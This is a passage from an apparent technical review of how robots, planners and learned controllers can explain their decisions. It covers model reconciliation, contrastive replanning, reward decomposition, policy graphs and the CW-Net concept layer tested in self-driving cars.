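| Identified the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Identified the cause and said nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The merged version usually found the cause, but it also repeated mistakes from irrelevant explainers. When the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, HEXAR gave only the right reason, while the merged version gave the right reason but added the false claim that the plan had been wrong.

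The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. The one error involved a faulty plan that left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book. For the question "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the selector chose the navigation explainer, which didn't have the information. The question sounded like one about navigation, and there was no failed step to indicate otherwise.

That case suggests that failures with more than one cause are harder to explain, and the test mostly avoided them. The researchers assigned each situation to one part of the robot, and the selector could choose only one explainer. If poor localisation and a bad plan together caused a failure, HEXAR would probably explain only one of them. Three of the researchers also judged the answers themselves, although they didn't know which system had produced each one. All the systems used the same small language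 model, so a stronger one might narrow HEXAR's lead.

### What the designers have to write down

The BDI and behaviour-tree methods build explanations from the conditions the program checked when it acted. These explanations are therefore more likely to be faithful than ones made up afterwards, but only if the designers described the program correctly.

Preferences are the procedure's weakest point. It infers that the agent preferred whatever it chose over the other available options. If the program in fact takes the first usable option on its list, "I preferred my own card" presents the order in which a programmer typed the options as a preference. Winikoff allows designers to mark such choices as ordered, but they have to remember to do so. For marked choices, the software leaves out preferences and cites only the conditions that ruled out earlier options.

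When links between actions and facts are missing, explanations leave out reasons. Love and colleagues show that if designers forget to record that an action changes a fact, the search can't trace that fact back to the action. AgentSpeaX likewise ignores internal steps if nobody has described their preconditions and effects. In either case, users can't tell that the answer is incomplete.

The names of goals and plans matter too, because the explanations reuse them. One answer from the coffee software includes "I desired to getShopCoffee". Davies and Esfandiari point out that a developer may be happy with a plan's internal identifier, but an ordinary user needs an answer in everyday terms. Rewriting the answers by hand can introduce errors. For his study, Winikoff manually put the software's output into English. In one scenario, a drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full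 explanation includes "I have a task to guide the first responder". The study lists guiding people and delivering supplies as separate services, so somebody apparently mislabelled the goal or mistranslated it.

Even a perfectly labelled tree can produce a false explanation, because it doesn't check whether the agent's beliefs are true. If the hospital robot's scanner mistakes a reflection on the floor for a bed, "the east corridor was not clear" accurately reports why the robot took a detour, even though the corridor was clear. The nurse can see the mistake by looking down the corridor. An engineer who wants to know why the robot made it has to examine the perception software, and if that is a neural network, there are no written conditions to read.

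## How can a planning system answer "why not something else?"

A BDI agent chooses among plans that programmers wrote in advance, so software can look up the options the agent didn't choose. A planner assembles its own plan from individual actions. It may never have generated the alternative a user asks about, so the software has to construct that alternative before it can explain what is wrong with it.

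### The planner's model

A planner uses a model that describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost, such as the time it takes. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action begins and the goal is met at the end. It is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over, so its model includes both as preconditions for moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, because the arm has to come to rest on the base. To carry a block across the room, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down.

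### Causal links

If someone asks why Fetch tucked its arm, the software can answer with a causal link. A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that requires that fact to be true, provided nothing in between makes it false. Tucking has two such links to moving, so the answer is "so that I could move".

Causal links are most useful when the steps they connect are far apart. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. An operator looking only at the afternoon's load would have seen no reason for the reversal.

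The same information can explain a change of plan. Fox and colleagues describe how ROSPlan, software that connects planners to robots, lists the facts that a plan's actions depend on, such as which places are connected, and alerts the planner if one of them changes. When a bed blocks the hospital robot's corridor, the software can report which fact changed and which step depended on it. If the change affects only a corridor the robot was not going to use, the list shows why the robot is continuing with its plan.

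A causal link shows the purpose of a step, but not that the step was the best way to achieve it. The software has to examine the alternatives to show that.

### Trying out the user's alternative

Fox and colleagues propose following the plan in the model up to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserting the user's action and letting the planner solve the rest. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, built a prototype around an existing planner:

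1. The user asks a contrastive question about the plan.
2. The software turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the model.
3. The planner solves the constrained problem.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The user compares the two plans.
6. The user can ask another question about either plan.

The planner needs no changes. To force an action into the plan, for example, the software gives that action an extra effect, "this has been done", and adds that fact to the goal.

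Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, work through an example in a warehouse with six shelves in a ring. The robots need these times to drive between neighbouring shelves:

| Shelves | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A robot called Jerry starts at shelf 3 and another called Tom at shelf 5. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Loading takes 2 minutes and unloading 1.5. Before a shelf can receive a pallet, a robot has to spend a minute preparing the shelf, which it can't do while carrying a pallet. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time.

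In the original plan, Tom prepares shelves 6 and 1 and then gets out of the way. Jerry takes pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1:

2 + 5 + 1 + 3 + 1.5 + 2 + 4 + 1.5 = 20 minutes

Tom stops at shelf 6 early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't take pallet 2. With that constraint, Tom prepares shelf 6, drives to shelf 1 to prepare it, and comes back for the pallet. Tom returns to shelf 1 with it after

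3 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 19 minutes

Meanwhile, Jerry waits at shelf 5 because, in the model, shelf 6 stays occupied until Tom reaches shelf 1. Jerry then needs 3 minutes to drive to shelf 6 and 1.5 minutes to unload, which brings the whole plan to 23.5 minutes. The user's idea would take 3.5 minutes longer.

### When the planner obeys only the letter of the question

Cashmore and colleagues asked a planner almost the same question, but required Tom to load the pallet when he would otherwise have left shelf 6. In the new plan, Tom loaded the pallet, immediately put it back on the same shelf and carried on as before. This plan also took 23.5 minutes, but the extra 3.5 minutes were just the time for loading and unloading. A user who saw only the totals couldn't tell that the new plan didn't test the idea.

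A planner that is forbidden to undo the user's action immediately can still return to its original plan a few steps later. Krarup and colleagues developed a stricter constraint, under which the user's action must lead to a goal through a chain of effects. They tested it on the question of why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4. The simple constraint produced a 23-minute plan in which nobody used the shelf. The strict one produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom put pallet 1 on the shelf and picked it up again, which is also unlikely to be what a user had in mind.

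The user may also be judging plans by a different standard from the planner's. If the planner minimises time but the user cares about energy, Fox and colleagues suggest pointing out the difference.

Sometimes the user's alternative is better, because planners often can't find the optimal plan for a large problem in the time available. In one of Krarup and colleagues' test problems, replacing a single randomly chosen action led to a plan about a third shorter than the original. In such a case, the accurate answer to "why not?" is that the planner hadn't found that plan.

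### What people asked and how they rated the answers

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and about 90% of all the questions were contrastive questions about a particular decision. In the household-robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues, less than a tenth of the questions were why-questions. The results probably differ because participants in the first study already knew the rules the planner was working under, so they had less need to ask about basic facts.

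In a second study, 20 people used the software to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans with the differences highlighted and the costs compared, while the others saw them side by side without these aids. The median response to statements that the explanations were satisfactory was "somewhat agree" in the first group and "neutral" in the second. The study didn't test whether anyone understood the plan better. Participants in the first group spent an average of 24 minutes examining a plan that takes 20 minutes to carry out, so this kind of exploration suits preparation better than supervision of a moving robot.

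Some participants also wanted to know the logic behind the planner's decisions. Comparing the two plans side by side shows that Tom's trip would take longer, but a user who doesn't know that robots can't prepare shelves while carrying pallets won't understand why Tom makes the extra journey.

### Correcting the user's model

Model reconciliation looks for the missing fact. Chakraborti and colleagues start from two models of the same task, the robot's model *R* and the user's model *U*. Let cost(*p*, *M*) be the cost of plan *p* according to model *M*, or infinity if the plan doesn't work in that model. Let best(*M*) be the lowest cost of any plan in *M*. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model but not in the user's:

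cost(*p*, *R*) = best(*R*)

cost(*p*, *U*) > best(*U*)

An explanation *E* is a set of corrections, each of which brings one item in the user's model into line with the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model:

cost(*p*, *U* + *E*) = best(*U* + *E*)

The software looks for the smallest *E* that meets this condition.

Suppose the hospital robot takes the west corridor to the ward, and a nurse wonders why it didn't take the east one. The nurse's beliefs differ from the robot's model in four ways. The nurse believes that the east door is open, that the west corridor takes 5 minutes instead of 6, that the basement route takes 8 minutes instead of 10, and that the battery is full when it is at 60%, which is enough for any route. The software can try each correction separately:

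| Correction to the nurse's model | East | West | Basement | Is west the best route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 min | 5 min | 8 min | No |
| The east door is locked | Impossible | 5 min | 8 min | Yes |
| The west corridor takes 6 minutes | 3 min | 6 min | 8 min | No |
| The basement route takes 10 minutes | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | No |
| The battery is at 60% | 3 min | 5 min | 8 min | No |

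The robot only needs to say, "The east door is locked." If it gave any or all of the other three corrections instead, the nurse would still expect it to take the 3-minute route.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose someone watching Fetch doesn't know that it must tuck its arm and lower its torso before moving, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to lack a separate crouching step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a "monotonic" explanation, which remains valid whatever other differences the user discovers. For Fetch, this explanation is that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

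A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the user expects, but this may make its plan less efficient. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) compared the options in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that matched the user's expectations needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

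### A test with a rescue robot

In the same study, 27 people played the commander of a rescue robot. On each of 12 maps, which might differ from the robot's, they judged whether the robot's route was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanations were corrections to the participant's map.

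Participants who asked for an explanation usually then judged the route correctly. The study had no group that judged the same routes without being able to ask, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of comparing routes. Model reconciliation assumes that a user with the right facts can find the best plan as well as the planner can. A user who can't may need to see the alternative worked out, even with all the right facts.

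### Estimating what the user believes

The 2017 method assumes the user's model is known. This is reasonable in the rescue task because the commander has the map from before the disaster. In most other settings, the robot has to estimate the model, for instance by learning from people's judgements of earlier plans.

A wrong estimate of what the user knows can make the explanation useless. If the hospital robot's software assumes that the nurse already knows about the locked door, it will find nothing to correct and the nurse will remain puzzled. If the nurse knows about the door but thinks the robot can open it, "the east door is locked" doesn't correct that belief. The reverse mistake, telling people something they already know, mostly wastes their time.

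Designers can reduce this risk by using the user's question as evidence. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface in which the user can state just part of the expected plan, such as "go through the east corridor". The software looks for the smallest set of corrections that lets the user properly compare the robot's plan with all plans matching that description. The user doesn't need to specify which of those plans they had in mind.

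Another approach allows for several possible user models. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) assume only that the user is unaware of some facts in the robot's model. Their software finds an explanation that would work even for the least informed user this assumption allows. In five test domains, these explanations were about as short as those for a user whose model was known.

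Replanning avoids the problem because it doesn't use a model of the user. But as Krarup and colleagues acknowledge, the system then can't tell whether the user left the conversation because they were convinced or because they gave up.

Even with a perfect estimate, a system may have to choose between equally short explanations. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value some of these explanations more than others, although they are equivalent in theory.

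### Explaining why no plan exists

Sometimes the user asks for something that no plan can achieve. If an action is impossible at a particular moment, the software can name the precondition that fails. Explaining why no sequence of actions reaches the goal is much harder, because the proof may require ruling out a vast number of sequences. Some programs produce formal certificates that a task is unsolvable, but these are meant for other programs to check. Others look for "excuses", which are changes to the starting situation that would make the task solvable, but these don't explain why the task is impossible as it stands.

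If the user has several goals, the software can look for a minimal conflict, a set of goals that can't all be achieved together but can be if any one of them is dropped. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, give the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they conflict, and shopping isn't part of the conflict. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to drop the match. A language model translates the question and the answer, while conventional planning software works out the conflicts. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a component that suggests some.

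For a single unreachable goal, Sreedharan and colleagues use abstraction: they simplify the model by leaving out certain kinds of facts. In one example, a rover must cross a grid containing rocks and soil samples. Leaving out the rocks also removes the rule that they block the way. Every plan that works in the full model still works in the simplified one, and others may too, so if the simplified model has no solution, neither does the full one.

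Their software first finds the simplest version of the model in which the task is still impossible. In the rover's case, this version includes the rocks but not the soil samples. It then removes the rocks, which makes the task solvable, and lists the subgoals that every solution must reach. Finally, it puts the rocks back and finds the first subgoal that the rover can no longer reach. The user learns where the rocks are and which square they cut off. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to problems that include quantities that change continuously.

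Sreedharan and colleagues asked online participants which explanations they preferred for why a delivery was impossible. In the first test, 95% of 39 people chose one of two concise explanations over a list of three failed plans. In the second, 75% of 60 other people chose one of two explanations that named the unreachable subgoal over one that only showed a failed plan. Random choice among the three options would have given 67%, so the second result is weak evidence. Neither test measured whether people understood the explanation.

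### How long the answers take

A user can wait a few seconds for a delivery robot's answer, but these methods sometimes take much longer. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about standard planning problems. For each problem, the median question took less than 4 seconds longer to solve than the original problem, but one question took almost two minutes longer. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within its time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. The system should not present such a failure as proof that the user's idea is impossible.

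Model reconciliation can be slower still, because the software may have to check the robot's plan against many partly corrected models. With *n* differences there are 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections, or 1,024 for ten differences. In one block-stacking problem, Chakraborti and colleagues' search took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five and nearly two hours with ten. Faster computers would shorten these times, but each additional difference doubles the number of possible sets.

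The researchers also tried replacing the full check with quicker tests, such as whether every action has a causal link. In two of four logistics problems, this cut the search from about 100 seconds to 36. But it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five, so the robot's plan would still not have been the best one in the user's corrected model.

Abstraction can be slow too. Sreedharan and colleagues' average times ranged from 0.8 seconds for lifts to 365 seconds for rovers. A car that has just braked would need a much faster method, or answers to likely questions prepared in advance.

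### Planners that search by sampling

Some planners don't search their options systematically. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, simulates many possible futures and runs most of its simulations on the actions that have done best so far. Baier and colleagues list explaining the decisions of Monte Carlo tree search as an existing line of planning research.

The records of such a search already contain a comparison between actions, but it may be unreliable. Suppose a car stuck behind a parked van runs 10,000 simulations, of which 9,800 begin with waiting and 200 with overtaking. If a passenger asks why the car didn't overtake, the software can compare the average results of the two options. However, the average for overtaking is based on few simulations because the early ones went badly, possibly by chance. Before answering, the software could run more simulations that begin with overtaking,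 which would be the sampling equivalent of replanning with a constraint.

Many motion planners, which compute a robot's path through space, try random positions. If such a planner finds no path, there may be none, or the planner may have missed a narrow gap. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) discusses explanations for these failures and for why a planner returned one trajectory instead of the one the user expected.

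### Persuading by leaving things out

A minimal explanation contains only what is needed to make the robot's plan look best. In the hospital example, the robot tells the nurse that the door is locked but not that the west corridor takes 6 minutes instead of 5. A nurse who knew about the delay might have fetched the medicine personally if a patient needed it within 5.5 minutes.

Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out as normal practice. Doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. As a safeguard, the method requires every correction to agree with the robot's model and the plan to be optimal in that model, so telling the nurse everything would not reveal a better route for the robot.

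That defence is convincing for the choice of route, but the nurse was making a different decision. The defence also fails if the planner hasn't found the optimal plan, or if its costs leave out something the user cares about, such as noise outside a patient's room. The safeguard is also a design choice, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without it, a planner could give explanations that are false according to its own model.

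People don't necessarily keep their own explanations short. In another part of the 2018 study, 22 participants explained routes to a teammate with an inaccurate map. The 12 who weren't told to be brief mostly passed on every difference between the maps. Most of the 10 who had to use as little information as possible gave minimal explanations. The maps differed in only a few places and nobody was in a hurry, so full explanations took little effort. A robot with more to explain could give the short answer first and the rest on request, but it should volunteer anything that affects the user's plans, such as a later arrival time.

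## How can a learned controller explain itself?

BDI agents and planners can explain their actions because someone wrote down their goals and the conditions for each action. A trained policy has no such record. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training sets without attaching reasons to them.

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train a policy, the system tries actions and receives a number called a reward after each one. A driving program might lose 200 points for a collision and gain one point for every second of progress. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it tends to choose actions that lead to a high total. The network doesn't need the reward function after training. When a ball rolls into the road, the network can compute a braking command from its sensor data without representing a child who might follow the ball.

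Some learned controllers compute a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The controller picks the action with the highest Q-value. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, point out that these values show how much higher the system rates one action than another, but not which rewards and penalties produced the difference.

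Researchers have used two approaches to explain a learned controller's decisions. Some use a separate process to reconstruct a reason after the decision, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Others change the network so that every decision has to pass through a step that people can read, and take a built-in explanation from that step.

### Splitting the expected reward

Designers often assemble a reward from several parts, such as safety, progress and comfort. If they keep the parts separate during training, the system can learn a Q-value for each one:

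*R*(*s*, *a*) = sum of *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) over all parts *i*

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [*R*ᵢ now + *γR*ᵢ one step later + *γ*²*R*ᵢ two steps later + …]

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) over all parts *i*

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The last line holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this for the more general case in which each part has its own weight. All the parts must be estimated under the same future policy. If the comfort part were estimated as though the car would drive purely for comfort from now on, the parts would no longer add up to the total.

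Suppose a ball has rolled into the road and the car can brake or continue. A collision costs 200 points, and the system's estimates imply a 4% chance of one if the car continues and 0.5% if it brakes. The expected cost of collisions is therefore 8 points for continuing and 1 point for braking. With invented values for the other parts, and no discounting, the comparison looks like this:

| Part of the reward | Brake | Continue | Advantage of braking |
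|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Distance from parked cars | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Progress | +2 | +5 | −3 |
| Comfort | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −3.5 | +3 |

The last column shows why the car braked instead of continuing. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such a list of differences a reward difference explanation. It also describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. Braking's disadvantages total 4.5 points, and the lower risk of a collision alone is worth 7. The car could therefore say, "I braked because continuing was more likely to cause a collision," and leave out the parked cars.

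The table also shows how close the decision was. The car would have continued if the estimated risk of a collision from continuing had been below 2.5%, the point where the advantages and disadvantages of braking cancel out. An engineer who thinks the car should brake at a 1% risk can see that the collision penalty is too low.

If the controller always picks the action with the highest total, these explanations are faithful in one important respect, because the parts add up to the number that determined the choice. But the parts are the network's estimates, and they can be wrong in ways that don't show in its behaviour. Anderson and colleagues found such an error in a program that played a simple strategy game. The program attacked friendly forts only when it had no other option, yet even its estimates for attacks on enemies included large penalties for damaging friendly forts. During training,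 it had sometimes made random moves, which occasionally hit friendly forts, and its estimates still allowed for such moves after it had stopped making them.

In the same study, 124 people without training in AI watched the program make 14 decisions. Some saw bars showing the expected reward for each part, some saw heat maps, and others saw both or neither. Only eight people noticed the exaggerated penalties, and all eight had seen the bars. People who saw the bars also described the program's decision-making better afterwards than people who didn't.

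When predicting the next move, however, people who had both kinds of explanation did worst at three of the 14 decisions, and people who had neither did best at those three. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The bars seem better suited to an engineer studying a recording than to a safety driver. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that reward bars did help people with a narrower task, judging what programs preferred in a highway simulation and in Pacman. Adding selected clips of the programs' behaviour generally didn't improve on the bars alone.

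Some rewards are harder to divide into parts. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a driving system that multiplies six scores for driving quality, so that a very good score on one can't make up for a very bad score on another. Because a product doesn't divide naturally into six amounts, the designers use a fixed rule to divide it according to how far each score falls short. A different rule would give a different explanation of the same decision. The eight resulting estimates (six for quality, one for collisions and leaving the road, and one for reaching the goal) come from a separate network that evaluates situations during training. They help engineers diagnose problems, but they don't select the car's actions.

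A user might also ask where an estimate came from. *D'BEAST* (2026) traces a driving program's preferences back to particular bad experiences in its training log, such as a collision in the simulator. To test whether an experience caused a preference, the software replays the training with and without that experience and measures how much the preference for one action over another changes. The method requires a complete training log and a repeatable training process, and it is more useful to an engineer afterwards than to a passenger during the ride.

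### Learning what the actions bring about

Reward parts don't describe the steps between an action and its payoff. A player who builds a supply depot in the strategy game StarCraft II gets no immediate reward for it. The depot allows a larger army, which later destroys enemy units.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) represents these steps in a causal graph. The graph resembles the causal models for behaviour trees, but each arrow from one quantity to another, such as from depots to army units, applies only when the program takes a certain action. People draw the arrows by hand. During training, the software records what happened before and after each action and fits an equation to each group of arrows, for example to predict the number of depots after the program builds one.

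To answer "why did you do A?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports the action's immediate effect and the last quantities before the reward, but not the links in between. To answer "why not B?", it uses the equations to simulate favourable conditions for B, then reports how these differ from the actual ones. In one example, a user asks why the program didn't build barracks. There is one supply depot, but the simulated case for barracks has three. The software answers that building a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

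The researchers tested the method on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the program playing, asked questions about them, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
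| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations learned very little from watching. The causal explanation beat both the list of variables and no explanation by statistically significant margins, but the more detailed version did not. Trust in the program didn't differ significantly between the groups, which may be reasonable, since Madumal and colleagues suggest the program was perhaps not a trustworthy player.

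However, the graph describes how the game works, and the policy may not use that information. A network could have learned to build a depot whenever a certain number on the screen is low, without estimating anything about future battles. To check how well the graph matches the policy, the researchers used the fitted equations to predict what trained programs would do next. The best equations were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% for a simulated walking robot, whose movements vary continuously. The StarCraft version had just four actions and nine variables.

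A car would need a much larger graph, and its explanations, like those from behaviour trees, would leave out any link the designers had forgotten.

### Describing a policy from recordings

An analyst can build a policy graph from recordings of the system in operation, without access to the network or its reward. The analyst describes each recorded moment in a few plain terms, such as "slow, crosswalk ahead, pedestrian ahead", and each distinct description becomes a node. For each node, software counts how often the system took each action and what came next, then turns the counts into probabilities.

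In the intention-aware version developed by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the analyst writes each proposed purpose, or desire *d*, as an action *a*_d that the system should take in a set of situations *S*_d. The software can then calculate the system's intention from any situation *s*, as the probability of reaching one of those situations and taking the action:

*I*_d(*s*) = sum over all paths *p* from *s* to *S*_d of *P*(*p*) × *P*(*a*_d | last situation in *p*)

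*P*(*p*), the probability of the whole path, is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A path ends when the system fulfils the desire, so the software doesn't count the same success twice.

Suppose the desire is to stop for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and recordings of a car show the following:

- **Far from the crosswalk:** the car brakes 60% of the time and is then always approaching slowly. It continues 40% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it reaches the crosswalk while the pedestrian is still there, and in the rest the pedestrian has gone.
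- **Approaching slowly:** the car reaches the crosswalk with the pedestrian still there 90% of the time.
- **At the crosswalk with the pedestrian there:** the car stops 90% of the time.

The software works backwards from the crosswalk, where the intention is 0.9. For the slow approach it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. From far away there are two paths:

0.6 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.756

When a user asks why the car braked, the software can answer that braking raised the probability of letting the pedestrian cross from 0.756 to 0.81. It gives this kind of answer only if the intention, measured by that probability, is above a minimum called the commitment threshold. A lower threshold lets the software attribute intentions to more of the car's behaviour, but more of those intentions go unfulfilled.

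Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in Overcooked, a game in which two programs cook and deliver soup together. With a threshold of 0.5, the method found a purpose for one program 77% of the time, and the program then fulfilled that purpose with a probability of 91%. In another kitchen, the programs that specialised in deliveries had an identifiable purpose only about 15% of the time, because they seemed to be idle the rest of the time.

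A long stretch without any purpose can be informative. In one run, it showed that a program was stuck because its partner wasn't passing it a plate. High values need more caution because they can reflect an easy task, as with the car in a traffic jam. In a few situations, even a program that chose its moves at random scored highly. To distinguish the effect of the system's choices from the ease of the task, Montese is developing a "potential intention", the highest value the system could reach if it always chose the best action for that desire. In the crosswalk example, it is 0.9 from far away because the pedestrian leaves 10% of the time even if the car does everything right. The car's actual value is 0.756, so it has some room for improvement.

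The explanations also depend heavily on the terms the analyst chooses. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues checked this by rebuilding a policy from the graph and letting it play. In one kitchen, the original pair averaged 108 points. The rebuilt policy lost all of those points when the descriptions left out the partner's location, and lost none when they included it.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded city drives of about 20 seconds each. They described each moment by eleven features, including speed, lane position and whether a pedestrian was ahead. They also defined desires by hand, including undesirable ones such as accelerating towards pedestrians. The recordings didn't include the colour of traffic lights, so they treated every light as red. A car that correctly drove through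 a green light would therefore count as failing to stop.

Policy graphs are weakest at answering "why not?" questions. In the crosswalk example, when the car continues, it goes on to stop for the pedestrian 67.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.9). The probability might not have fallen to that level if the car had continued on the occasion when it braked, because it may have continued mainly when the pedestrian was further away, which the descriptions don't record. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that such questions need a causal model in addition to statistics. If the system never took the alternative action in the recordings, there is no data to compare.

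### Making the planner decide through concepts

A built-in explanation avoids the need to infer a controller's reasons from outside. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) presents the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which the researchers tested in a real car belonging to the robotaxi company Motional. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026.

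The original planner was experimental. A generator proposes trajectories, a neural network processes them together with the scene, and a final layer gives each trajectory a reward. The car follows the trajectory with the highest reward. The values inside the network have no names, so an engineer can see which trajectory was chosen but not which factors raised its reward.

CW-Net changes the end of this process:

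1. The original network processes the scene as before. The researchers freeze its weights, so further training can't alter them.
2. A new concept layer turns the network's internal values into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. A new reward layer replaces the old one and has to use the concept scores to rate the trajectories.
4. The car follows the best-rated trajectory, and a display shows the concepts.

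Training adjusts only the new layers, which learn to recognise concepts from labelled driving scenes and to reproduce the original planner's decisions. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

The restriction changed driving performance by less than 1% in benchmark tests, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account by one of the researchers. That figure is an average over many scenes, and two planners with the same average can still behave differently in a particular scene. An explanation from CW-Net therefore applies to the modified planner and not necessarily to the original.

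The concepts themselves were less dependable. In the 2024 preprint, they had low precision, which is the share of a classifier's detections that are correct. Precision can be low even when the classifier is right about most scenes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scenes contain a nearby cyclist. A classifier that detects 18 of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other scenes is right 95% of the time. But only 18 of its 67 detections are correct, so its precision is 27%. A safety driver who saw "close to cyclist" on the display would usually find no cyclist nearby.

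### Cars, a cone and a cyclist

The researchers tested CW-Net on a private track with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. In one episode, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist, which Tomov attributes to the planner's training data.

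Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's belief and showed that it was wrong, but it tested CW-Net's explanation less directly. The researchers could have tested the explanation more directly by lowering the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" inside the network and checking whether the car drove on.

In another episode, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's explanations indicated that it wasn't. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because an emergency braking procedure took over at close range. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the explanations.

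The two accounts describe the fault differently. MIT News reports that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car was detecting the cyclist properly but the planner wasn't using the detection in its decisions. Both could be true if the car's perception software detected the cyclist and the planner didn't use the information. Either way, the driver can conclude that the car was relying on its last line of defence, even though it had stopped correctly every time.

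The preprint also describes an episode with parked cars, for which the researchers used a variant that computed the concepts alongside the planner. The concept scores therefore had no influence on the car's trajectory, so the explanation was not built in, and the episode can't support the claim that CW-Net shows what caused the car's behaviour.

Three episodes on a track can show that a driver's beliefs changed, but not how often such explanations help, so the researchers also ran studies online. The preprint reports one study with 120 participants. In the version published in *Nature*, the online studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas, and MIT News reports that explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. The participants were not experts, so the result is relevant to passengers as well as safety drivers. But they weren't in a moving car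 and didn't have to watch the road while reading the display.

### Does CW-Net name the real cause?

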